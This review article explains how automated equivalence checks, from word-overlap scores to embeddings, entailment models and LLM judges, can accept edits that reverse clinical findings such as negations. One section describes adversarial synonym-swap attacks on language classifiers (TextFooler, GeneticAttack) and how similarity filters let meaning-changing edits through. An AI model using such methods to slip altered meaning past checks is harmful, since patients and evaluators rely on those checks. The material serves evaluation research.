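# When automated equivalence checks accept edits that change clinical, legal or scientific meaning

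## What an automated equivalence check does

An equivalence check is an automated procedure that decides, or scores, whether two texts mean the same. Developers and evaluators of language technology rely on such checks because nobody can read every pair of texts that a large test or a busy product produces. The checks matter most in medicine, law and science, where one word can carry the point of a whole sentence. Take an invented line from a radiology report:

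> Pneumothorax is absent on today's repeat chest radiograph, the left drain remains in place and heart size looks entirely normal.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the drain lets it out. Changing "absent" to "present" reverses the finding, so a team that was about to remove the drain now has a reason to leave it in. The change is clinically significant, meaning that it can alter a clinician's understanding of the patient or the patient's care. It is also a minimal edit, a change of one or a few words that leaves the rest of the text intact.

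The edit looks small on two simple scores. Word error rate is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference text. Here the edit replaces one word in twenty, so the rate is 5 percent. Token Jaccard is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. Each version has 20 distinct words, and they share 19 of the 21 that occur in either, so the score is 19/21, or about 0.90 out of 1.

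Evaluators use automated equivalence checks to filter reworded test inputs. A robustness test rewords a model's input and counts how often its answer changes, but the count means little unless the rewordings keep the original meaning. For example, in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite medical exam questions in ten ways, including expanding abbreviations and switching to lay language, and screened the rewrites before testing any model on them. Researchers also use these checks to score generated text, such as a draft report or a translation, by its closeness to a human-written reference. A company or hospital can also rely on a check's score to approve transcripts, translations or simplified documents for readers.

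### Counting shared words

Overlap scores measure how many words or characters two texts share. They include word error rate, token Jaccard, BLEU (the usual score in machine translation) and ROUGE (which comes from summarisation). *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes BLEU as counting the word runs in the candidate text that recur in the reference, typically runs of one to four words, then taking a geometric average over the lengths and penalising very short candidates. For the reversed sentence, the fractions of runs that recur are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 14/17, and their geometric average is about 0.87. ROUGE on single words measures how much of the reference recurs in the candidate, which here is 19/20.

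Replacing "looks" with "appears" and leaving "absent" unchanged again gives a word error rate of 1/20, Jaccard of 19/21, BLEU of 0.87 and ROUGE of 19/20. An overlap score shows that a word has changed but not which word. For the same reason, it cannot recognise synonyms, so "no pneumothorax seen" and "pneumothorax is absent" share only one word. Token Jaccard ignores word order, so "the bleed caused the fall" and "the fall caused the bleed" get a perfect score. BLEU accounts for order only within short runs of words, and Zhang and colleagues note that it penalises a swap of cause and effect only mildly when the clauses are long.

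These scores are reasonably defensible because they take little compute, anyone can recompute them by hand, and the aim in speech recognition is to reproduce the speaker's exact words.

### Comparing vectors

Embedding similarity was meant to fix the trouble with synonyms. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers whose values depend on the surrounding words. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) by default averages these vectors into one for the whole sentence. The check then computes the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors. It multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Texts with no words in common can now get a high similarity score.

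Cosine similarity sums over every coordinate of the two vectors, so reversing a finding can lower the score only slightly if a small part of the vector encodes it. As a simplified example, suppose that a sentence vector has length 1, that a twentieth of its squared length encodes whether the finding is present or absent, and that the edit flips the sign of exactly that part. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) gives a similar explanation for praise and blame in film reviews. A small classifier trained for the purpose can read the polarity from the vector, but the polarity makes up too little of the vector to change the cosine much. Whether clinical negation behaves the same way is a separate question. If it does, the vectors still contain the information, and the check loses it when comparing them.

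BERTScore compares texts word by word. It keeps the word vectors separate and pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, again by cosine. Averaging the best matches over the candidate's words gives precision, averaging them over the reference's words gives recall, and the final score is their harmonic mean. In the opening example, nineteen words are paired with their own counterparts. If those matches were perfect, the average would be 0.95 even if the altered word scored zero. They will not be quite perfect, because the altered word also slightly shifts its neighbours' vectors. An optional setting gives more weight to rare words, which would make a change to "pneumothorax" count for more, but not a change to "no", which is one of the most common words in radiology reports.

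### Why opposites lie close together

In practice, "absent" and "present" score well above zero for similarity because of how models learn words. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) traces the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, to work by Harris and Firth in the 1950s. A model that learns by guessing missing words from their neighbours will therefore give similar vectors to words that fill the same gaps, as "absent" and "present" both do in "Pneumothorax is ___ on today's radiograph".

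Opposites can replace each other in a sentence unusually well. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) explains that opposites share most of their properties and differ saliently along one dimension; a giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but differ in height. Swapping one opposite for the other inverts the meaning while the sentence stays grammatical and plausible. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of "east" and "west", and of "expensive" and "inexpensive". The surrounding text still gives a faint clue to the difference. A note that records a pneumothorax is more likely to go on to mention breathlessness or a drain than one that records its absence, and a model with enough text can learn this, but the two contexts have much more in common.

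Later training can make this problem worse. Many embedding models are trained contrastively, which pulls the vectors of paired texts together and pushes those of unpaired texts apart. When the pairs are titles with their articles, or queries with matching documents, the model learns to give texts on the same topic similar vectors. Naser Moghadasi argues that two reviews that differ only in calling a film superb or dreadful would make a nearly ideal pair.

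The closeness of opposites in word vectors is avoidable. Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted existing vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms. They pushed the listed antonyms apart to a set minimum distance, drew the synonyms together, and added a third term that held the rest of the space roughly in place. But this adjustment makes the vectors less suitable for other uses. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that different tasks need a different balance between topic and negation. A clinician searching an archive for pneumothorax probably also wants the reports that rule it out, so the closeness of opposites helps with that search.

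### Extracting the findings

Some checks compare what two texts report rather than how they word it. In radiology, one such check uses *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a model that takes in a report and fills in 14 slots. It builds on the labelling scheme of *CheXpert* (2019), a large set of chest X-rays with their reports. Thirteen slots cover observations such as pneumothorax, fracture or support devices, and each can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Negative means that the radiologist confidently rules out the observation, while blank means that the report never mentions it. The last slot, "No Finding", is positive or blank. The check labels both texts and compares the slots.

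This works very well on the opening example, where pneumothorax changes from negative to positive and the check detects it. But if an edit moves the drain from the left side to the right, no slot changes, because the scheme has a slot for devices but not for sides, and any information without a slot is dropped before the comparison starts.

A richer scheme loses less information. RadGraph, which *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022) uses for scoring, marks stretches of text as anatomy or observation and records each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It also adds links for location and modification, so that "left" can be connected to the term it modifies. Any such score still depends on the extraction software. In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the weak points of extraction as the scheme's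 level of detail, parsing errors and unfamiliar kinds of report.

### Testing implication in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and labels whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). This task is called natural language inference (NLI). In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use it to check equivalence, on the principle that two sentences mean the same thing if each implies the other. They run the model once in each direction and accept the pair only if both runs return "entailment". They also put the context before both texts, because an answer like "Paris." implies little without the question about the capital of France.

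Two-way entailment is the first of these methods designed to test meaning in a strict sense. The sentence with "absent" contradicts the one with "present", even though the other nineteen words match. Testing both directions also catches omissions. If an edit deletes the clause about the heart, the full sentence still implies the shortened one, so the edit passes a one-way test. It fails the two-way test because the shortened sentence implies nothing about heart size.

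The test does not measure how much a difference matters. Omitting the word "entirely" breaks the implication in one direction, and so does omitting a penicillin allergy. On related grounds, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that directional implication is the wrong relation for comparing answers, because it separates a short answer from a long one that gives the same fact. The test is also limited by the entailment model, a classifier that has learned to approximate implication from examples. If it never learned from them that a pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, it has no basis for treating a sentence that uses the term as equivalent to one that spells it out.

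### Asking a language model

The LLM judge is a large language model prompted to compare or grade texts. In principle it can detect any difference that can be found from the words and the model's medical knowledge, including changes in side or dose and omissions. In practice, which differences count depends largely on the prompt. Alkaeed and colleagues instruct their judge to reject a reworded question if the diagnosis, medication, symptoms or recorded findings change, and they list details that must stay constant, including severity, timing, side, numbers and negation. *VISTA* (2026), which groups the answers of models that work with images and text, tells its judge to "ignore differences in wording or detail level" and focus on the core claim. If the word "left" were dropped from the opening sentence, a judge following the clinical prompt should reject the result, but one following the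 *VISTA* prompt could reasonably accept it.

A judge model can also return a verdict without applying the stated criteria. Yang and colleagues address this by giving the model less to decide. The model breaks two reports into single findings and matches them, under a rule that contradictory statements earn no credit. Fixed code then computes the score.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most of these methods produce a number, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into the yes or no an evaluator needs. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes this step for BERTScore, where an answer counts as correct only if its score reaches the threshold.

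The check makes a false acceptance when it treats two texts as equivalent although the meaning that matters has changed, and a false rejection when it treats them as different although that meaning is the same. The table shows token Jaccard scores for three rewrites of the opening sentence. The third reads: "No pneumothorax on today's repeat chest film; left drain still in situ, normal heart size."

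| Rewrite | Same meaning? | Jaccard | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "absent" becomes "present" | no | 19/21 = 0.90 | reject | false acceptance | false acceptance |
| "looks" becomes "appears" | yes | 19/21 = 0.90 | false rejection | accept | accept |
| free rewrite | yes | 11/24 = 0.46 | false rejection | false rejection | accept |

Lowering the threshold removes false rejections but also lets the reversal through. No threshold handles all three edits correctly, because the reversal scores as high as the harmless synonym and well above the faithful rewrite. A better score would rank the edits more accurately, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

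The right cutoff for accepting an edit depends on which error does more harm. If a check approves transcripts, a false rejection means someone has to look again, while a false acceptance may put a wrong finding into the record. In a robustness test, a false acceptance makes a model that rightly changed its answer look unstable, while false rejections tend to remove the loosest rewordings and make the test easier.

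Thresholds also can't be reliably reused across versions of a metric. BERTScore's raw values fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that subtracts a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divides by 1 − b. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.75. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of texts, but a text that passed a cut-off of 0.90 on the raw scale would now fail it.

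Checks that use an entailment model's probabilities also need thresholds. Alkaeed and colleagues require a high enough probability of entailment in both directions, a low enough probability of contradiction, and agreement from at least two of three models. They set the entailment threshold at 0.85 after comparing candidate values with the verdicts of two LLM judges, and a clinician's audit followed. The comparison is a sensible way to avoid an arbitrary number, but it would not reveal an error that the entailment models and the LLM judges share.

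### Similarity and equivalence for a purpose

Thresholds are awkward because similarity and equivalence differ in kind. Similarity is a matter of degree, and two texts can be similar in many respects at once. Researchers commonly test embedding models against human ratings, which are also graded. On the scale Cao describes, 0 means different topics, 0.6 means rough equivalence with some important information different or missing, and 1 means complete equivalence. A conscientious rater could give the reversed sentence 0.6. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists the use of similarity as a proxy for equivalence as a limitation of embedding methods.

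Kuhn and colleagues define equivalence as a relation with three properties: every text is equivalent to itself, the order of the two texts makes no difference, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A similarity score with a threshold lacks the third property. For example, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.90, changing "looks" to "appears" scores 19/21 and passes, and then changing "remains" to "stays" also scores 19/21 and passes. But the first and last versions share 18 words out of 22, which scores 0.82 and fails. The grouping procedure in *VISTA* handles this problem by putting all answers connected by a chain of matches into one group, so two answers can end up together even if the judge compared them directly and found no match.

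A few kinds of expression are equivalent whatever the comparison is for. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, chose physical measurements as a test case for this reason, since 1 meter and 100 centimeters are always the same length. Whether ordinary sentences are equivalent usually depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hoche and colleagues tie the comparison to a question, and count two answers as equivalent when they give the same fact in reply. In the opening example, the "absent" and "present" versions are equivalent if the question is whether the heart is enlarged, so a model that answers differently for each has made a mistake. But a model that gives the same answer for both when asked whether the drain can come out is probably wrong.

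## Adding or removing a negation in a clinical text

Inserting or deleting the word "no" is about the smallest edit that can reverse a clinical finding. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) tested how far this edit lowers the score an LLM judge gives. They were interested in training, where automatically comparing a junior radiologist's draft report with a senior's corrected version could show the junior which corrections matter.

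The language model Llama 3.1 copied existing reports with one negation changed, for example from "broken arm" to "no broken arm". Four judges, all small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then scored pairs of identical reports and pairs of original and altered reports out of 10. They were prompted to focus on technical content rather than style. A hospital can run models of this size on its own servers without sending patient data elsewhere.

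| Judge | Identical reports | One negation changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| BioMistral | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

Llama 3.1's scores changed most, but they were still 8 or higher when "back muscle spasm" became "no back muscle spasm". Mistral gave altered reports higher scores than BioMistral and Llama 2 gave identical ones, so no single cutoff could work for all four judges. The experiment was small and the results are plain averages, so the gaps of 0.2 may be noise. Two of the three altered pairs that Pearson and colleagues print also contain a second, unintended reversal. In one, the edit adds "no" to the muscle spasm and also removes it from the nerve compression. Some of the high scores therefore went to reports that disagreed on two findings.

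The judges' scores are understandable because the prompt asked how similar the reports were, and a report that reverses one finding in ten still agrees on the other nine. Partial credit is useful to a teacher tracking a trainee's progress, but a hospital that treated 8 out of 10 as "the same report" would wrongly accept the report with the missing spasm.

### Negated sentences in general-purpose embeddings

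Cao measured the same weakness in eight general-purpose embedding models, using everyday sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A tool negated the first sentence of each pair ("The horse is not white"), and Cao checked whether the original had a higher cosine with its negation or with its partner. When people had rated the partner as nearly unrelated, the negation was closer to the original in 99 percent of cases, which is defensible because the negation keeps the topic. More worryingly, the negation was still closer about 23 percent of the time when people had rated the partner as a close paraphrase. In one model, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine of 0.82 with a good paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation.

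Cao's repair leaves the model alone and changes how much each coordinate of the vector counts. For each training example, Cao takes a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, and subtracts each coordinate's contribution to the cosine with the negation from its contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase. The average of these differences, v, is high for coordinates that help to tell the two apart. After rescaling so that the largest v is 1, the weight of coordinate k is

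w(k) = exp(a · v(k)) / Σ exp(a · v(i)),

where the sum runs over all coordinates. The check multiplies the vectors by these weights before taking the cosine. At a = 0 every coordinate counts equally, and a larger a favours the coordinates that carry negation.

The weighting raised the share of close paraphrases that ranked above the negation from 77.3 to 81.9 percent, but the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7. Cao also tried a harder benchmark that mixes negations with antonyms, so the correct paraphrase may combine the two. The models picked the right one of three candidates 59 percent of the time. Weights from the simple negations added about 2 points. Weights from 200 of the benchmark's own examples added about 15, which still left a quarter of the answers wrong.

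Part of the problem is wording rather than negation. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's test sentences, natural reversals had a token Jaccard of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites had only 0.06. A score that follows wording will therefore be higher for the reversal. Cao's comparison has a similar imbalance. The better embeddings do register the difference between reversals and paraphrases. When Frias matched the two for overlap, the best two of nine embedding set-ups scored a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time.

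Edits in real use aren't matched for overlap, though. Frias audited a guard in a working product that was supposed to stop rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The guard approved any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.60. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.9608 against a version that began with "Administer". The guard approved all 56 meaning-changing edits, along with all 15 faithful rewrites. Changing the embedding model did not help. A rule that combined cosine similarity with token Jaccard reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of texts, but 0.53, close to guessing, on a set written in a separate session. These sets are small, and one person labelled them.

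Retraining the embedding model is a more thorough fix. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on sentence triples written by a language model improved results on negation benchmarks and left general performance about the same. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), a model that matches images with text barely separated "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) from "no pleural effusion" until it was trained on opposing clinical statements.

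### Rules for detecting negation

Clinical software searched for negations directly long before these embeddings existed. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced NegEx, a short set of rules whose descendants are still in use. The program first marks the words in a sentence that name a finding or disease listed in a medical dictionary. It then searches for phrases from a list of 35. Phrases such as "no" and "without" negate a finding that follows them with at most five words in between, and some other phrases negate a finding that precedes them. The list also includes pseudo-negations such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative", which look like denials but are skipped by the program.

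In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the five-word window correctly includes edema. But in another of the paper's examples, "no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so the rule as stated would wrongly mark that finding as absent too.

On 1,000 sentences from intensive-care discharge summaries, NegEx had a precision of 84.5 percent (the share of findings it marked as negated that were negated) and a recall of 77.8 percent (the share of all negated findings that it caught). Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82 percent of the correct detections. Such a short list can work because doctors have few ways of writing that a finding is absent.

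Later systems did better still, but *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) challenged the view of many practitioners that the problem was solved. Wu and colleagues ran a version of NegEx, without modifying it, on four collections of medical text and computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It scored 95.3 on reports from Pittsburgh, where its developers worked, and 82.1, 71.3 and 62.3 on the other three. The 62.3 is imprecise because the test portion of that collection has only 48 negated terms, but a classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on text from the same collection scored 93.5 on it.

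Negation detection is easy to tune to local notes because someone with a sample of them can add the missing phrases or train a classifier on them. Getting it to work on other notes is hard, partly because note types differ and partly because annotators follow different rules. One collection counts "afebrile" as a denial of fever, while the others don't, since the word has no separate negative beside it. Extra data from elsewhere helped little, as a classifier trained on a fifth of one collection did about as well on outside text as one trained on all of it. Wu and colleagues found no single factor that explained the drop in performance on outside text.

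### Detection in radiology reports in 2026

Later work on radiology shows the same divide. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, ran two existing detectors on 984 reports from an American health system without training either on local text. Van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, trained on local text, as did Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*. Weng and colleagues used 6,000 reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and also gave current language models ten worked examples each.

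| Study | Detector | Local examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | medspaCy (rules) | none | 0.492 |
| Su and colleagues | CAN-BERT (trained model) | none | 0.777 |
| van Es and colleagues | RobBERT (trained model) | Dutch clinical records | 0.961 |
| Weng and colleagues | three trained models | 4,200 reports | 0.982–0.985 |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Chat | 10 reports | 0.974 |
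| Weng and colleagues | Gemma 4 | 10 reports | 0.957 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-Plus | 10 reports | 0.950 |

The studies define negation differently, so differences of a few points between their results mean little. Detection on familiar text is now very good, and a general model given ten examples performs almost as well as one trained on thousands. The 2026 figures cover only twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", at a single institution. Weng and colleagues want the method validated at other institutions before anyone relies on it.

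### Scope, doubt, double negatives and "non-"

Most negations in the reports are plain denials, so average scores hide errors on harder forms. One harder form is a negation followed by a list, where it may not apply to every item. In the Dutch study, 41 percent of the rule-based detector's false alarms came from applying a negation to too many words, as in "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", where the patient does have the abrasion. A detector with this weakness can miss an edit that changes "no cyanosis, clubbing or edema" to "no cyanosis, but clubbing and edema", which reverses two findings but keeps the only negative word.

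"Cannot be excluded" contains a negative but leaves the suspicion open. Weng and colleagues group it with positive findings so that an alert still goes out, and Su and colleagues also label uncertain findings as not negated. This is sensible for alerts but a poor basis for an equivalence check, because "pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" get the same label. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a chest X-ray dataset, uses a rule that searches for a negative phrase in the 50 characters before a finding. The rule handled 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences correctly, and in the other six the negative phrase was too far back. A fixed window can also include a negative that applies to a different finding. In "No focal consolidation; however, pneumonia cannot be completely excluded", the first word is only 33 characters before "pneumonia", so a rule that checked only the preceding text would mark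 the pneumonia as absent.

Double negatives need similar care. NegEx handles "not ruled out" correctly because the whole phrase is on its list. A detector triggered by "deny" alone would classify "did not deny chest pain" as a report of no chest pain.

The prefix "non-" is sometimes a negation and sometimes part of a name. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* describes a program that correctly treats the prefix as a negation in "non-diabetic patients". Treating "non-Hodgkin lymphoma" the same way would wrongly record the patient's cancer as absent. Dictionaries can help prevent this error. NegEx, for instance, matches the longest listed term before it looks for negations. But an equivalence check that relies on negation detection can still miss the deletion of "non-" from "non-Hodgkin lymphoma". The edit changes the diagnosis to a different cancer with different treatment,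 yet a detector that correctly recognises both names will report a disease as present in each version.

### From a detected negation to a lower score

A system can detect that a finding is negated without lowering a similarity score because of it. A negation detector only labels each finding, so another rule has to compare the labels across the two texts and decide how much a mismatch should lower the score. Pearson and colleagues saw this gap in Llama 3.1. Of the four judges, it wrote the explanations most faithful to the reports, but its scores stayed too high.

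Their own repair shows how a detected reversal can still get lost. It extracts the medical terms from both reports and asks Llama 3.1 whether each shared term appears in the same context. The score is then

matched / (matched + 1.5 × mismatched + 2 × missing + 1 × surplus),

where "missing" terms occur only in the senior's report and "surplus" terms only in the junior's. Suppose that two reports share ten findings and the model correctly spots that one is reversed. The score is 9/10.5, or 0.86. With thirty shared findings it is 29/30.5, or 0.95. The longer the report, the less a reversal counts, even with flawless detection. The method did bring scores closer to radiologists' own ratings, matching them to the nearest whole number in 67 percent of cases against 43 percent for Llama 3.1 alone. Agreement with a graded rating is a different aim from catching every reversal.

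Cosine similarity dilutes the effect of a negation in much the same way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, reports that adding "not" to a concept shifts its vector by about 31 percent of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the two vectors have equal length, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

A veto avoids the dilution by rejecting any pair in which a shared finding changes from present to absent, whatever the overall score. It also produces more false rejections. If a detector mislabels one finding in fifty and two faithful versions of a report have twenty findings each, the chance of at least one mistake among the forty labels is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent, assuming independent errors. The real figure should be much lower for minimal edits, because a detector will usually make the same mistake on both copies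 of an unchanged sentence. A person would probably need to look at the pairs a veto rejects when the text has been freely rewritten.

### Negated questions and current models

Replacing these small judges with a current model may not be enough. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions in plain and negated form, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the most responsive judge in the radiology experiment, did worst at 71 percent.

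The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the open models process negation. The negative word weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as Paris when the answer is a capital city. The model still gives the original answer if that answer has strong enough support. Training the models to shift more when they were more confident in the original answer reduced the failures.

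The evidence bears only indirectly on clinical checks, because people rarely ask questions like "what is not a capital", and a judge that sees both versions of a report side by side has an easier task than a model answering one odd question. But medical models also have trouble with negation. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests whether models choose wrongly negated answers about chest X-rays. On one set of questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 70 percent and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 15 percent, though the larger model did slightly better on another set.

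Such failures can also distort a robustness test. If the equivalence check accepts a negated question as a harmless rewording, the test will rate a model as stable for ignoring the negation and repeating its answer.

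## Reworded exam questions used to test medical models

Tests of medical models can change a question's meaning when they reword it. This problem carried over from older tests of general language models, which replaced words with supposed synonyms until the model's answer changed.

### Synonym swaps filtered by similarity

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known test of this kind. The program first deletes each word of a text in turn to find the ones that most affect the tested model's answer. For each important word, it takes up to 50 near neighbours from word vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to push antonyms apart. It keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the same part of speech. It then tries each candidate in the sentence and discards it if the new sentence's vector is too far from the old one's. If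 a remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the program stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence and moves to the next word.

On one set of film reviews, these swaps cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 86 to 11.5 percent. Jin and colleagues also had people rate how similar 100 altered sentences were to their originals in each of two tasks, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment questions. When people classified the sentences themselves, their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92 percent of cases for film reviews and 85 percent for entailment questions.

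An example from the paper helps explain why entailment did worse. "A kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so swapping "kid" for "girl" changes the correct answer from entailment to neutral. Jin and colleagues list this as an error of their method. A model that changed its answer to neutral would be right, but TextFooler would count it as fooled.

TextFooler's search probably makes such cases more common than they would be among random swaps. It looks for edits that change the model's answer, and an edit that changes the meaning is more likely to do that. If the similarity filter accepts even a few sentences whose meaning has changed, the search will tend to find them.

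### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked the edits made by TextFooler and an earlier program, GeneticAttack. They thought earlier researchers had overrated such edits by asking people about similarity, since people often call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. One edit changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and another changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike".

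Alkaeed and colleagues mistakenly cite Morris and colleagues for the claim that 38 percent of the edits changed the meaning. That figure is the share of edits that introduced grammatical errors, according to an automatic grammar checker. The share was 50 percent for TextFooler and 32 percent for GeneticAttack. For meaning, Morris and colleagues report average ratings rather than a percentage. The ratings still support the broader point that similarity filters let through sentences whose meaning has changed.

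Morris and colleagues then added the grammar checker to TextFooler and raised its cosine thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. On the same film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent. This drop doesn't show how much of BERT's apparent fragility came from edits that changed the meaning, because a stricter filter also rejects faithful edits and gives the search fewer options.

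The outcome of such a test depends heavily on its filter. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack's developers had reported for GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues used the same filter with both search methods, GeneticAttack's method did slightly better.

The 0.98 threshold may also be too lenient for medical questions. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that swapping one word changes a similarity score less in a longer text. A medical exam question can be a long paragraph, so a change from "denies chest pain" to "reports chest pain" could pass even at 0.98.

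According to the same paper, when an edit passes the filter and changes the tested model's answer, either the model or the filter may be wrong. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". The similarity filter accepts the edit and the entailment model correctly changes its answer to contradiction, so the usual method would count that correct answer as an error.

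Morris tested how easily filters fail by attacking two of them directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms. At any given threshold, these attacks succeeded less than half as often as ordinary synonym attacks did on the classifiers. This is fairly good evidence for similarity filters, because it suggests that most answer changes in such tests are real errors by the tested model. But three antonyms should be easier to detect than one, and a single word can reverse a clinical finding.

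### An entailment filter for medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues replaced the similarity filter with two-way entailment. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question in ten ways, which gave 2,000 rewrites. The answer options stayed the same. For an original question p and a rewrite p′, an entailment model estimates the probability e that one text implies the other and the probability c that it contradicts it. The model accepts the rewrite if

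e(p → p′) ≥ 0.85, e(p′ → p) ≥ 0.85, c(p → p′) < t and c(p′ → p) < t,

where t is a separate threshold for contradiction. The probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral add up to 1, so the first two conditions already limit c to 0.15. The last two conditions make a difference only if t is 0.15 or lower.

Requiring two of the three entailment models to agree protects against errors made by only one model. However, only one was trained on entailment examples from clinical notes, so the two general models can outvote it when both misclassify an edit to a medical term.

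The filter kept 1,776 rewrites. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, reviewed these and rejected 23. A licensed clinician who couldn't see their verdicts rejected 15. The clinician then reviewed the judges' 23 rejections, confirmed 15 and restored 8, which left 1,761 rewrites for the test. These counts imply that the judges caught every rewrite the clinician objected to and wrongly rejected eight others. That is a good result, but it rests on only 15 rewrites that changed the meaning and one clinician's opinion.

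### What the clinician's audit can establish

Alkaeed and colleagues report 98 to 99 percent agreement between the clinician and the entailment filter, and take this as validation of the filtering process. The agreement is good evidence that most questions in the final set kept their original meaning. It is much weaker evidence of how well the filter catches changes in meaning, because there may have been few to catch. GPT-4o-mini had strict instructions to preserve every clinical fact, including negation, side, severity and dose, and to leave a question unchanged if it couldn't apply a rewrite safely.

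The agreement is weak evidence of how well the filter works, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, the filter discards 224 rewrites more or less at random. In the second, it catches 90 percent of the rewrites whose meaning changed.

| | Altered rewrites at the start | Altered rewrites removed | Faithful rewrites removed | Altered rewrites left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless filter | 17 | 2 | 222 | 15 |
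| Good filter | 150 | 135 | 89 | 15 |

Both filters keep 1,776 rewrites, of which the clinician would reject 15, as in the study. Someone would have to check the 224 discarded rewrites to distinguish the filters, because those contain 2 altered questions in the first case and 135 in the second. Alkaeed and colleagues report no audit of those 224. The clinician's second round covered only rewrites that passed the entailment filter but that the LLM judges then rejected.

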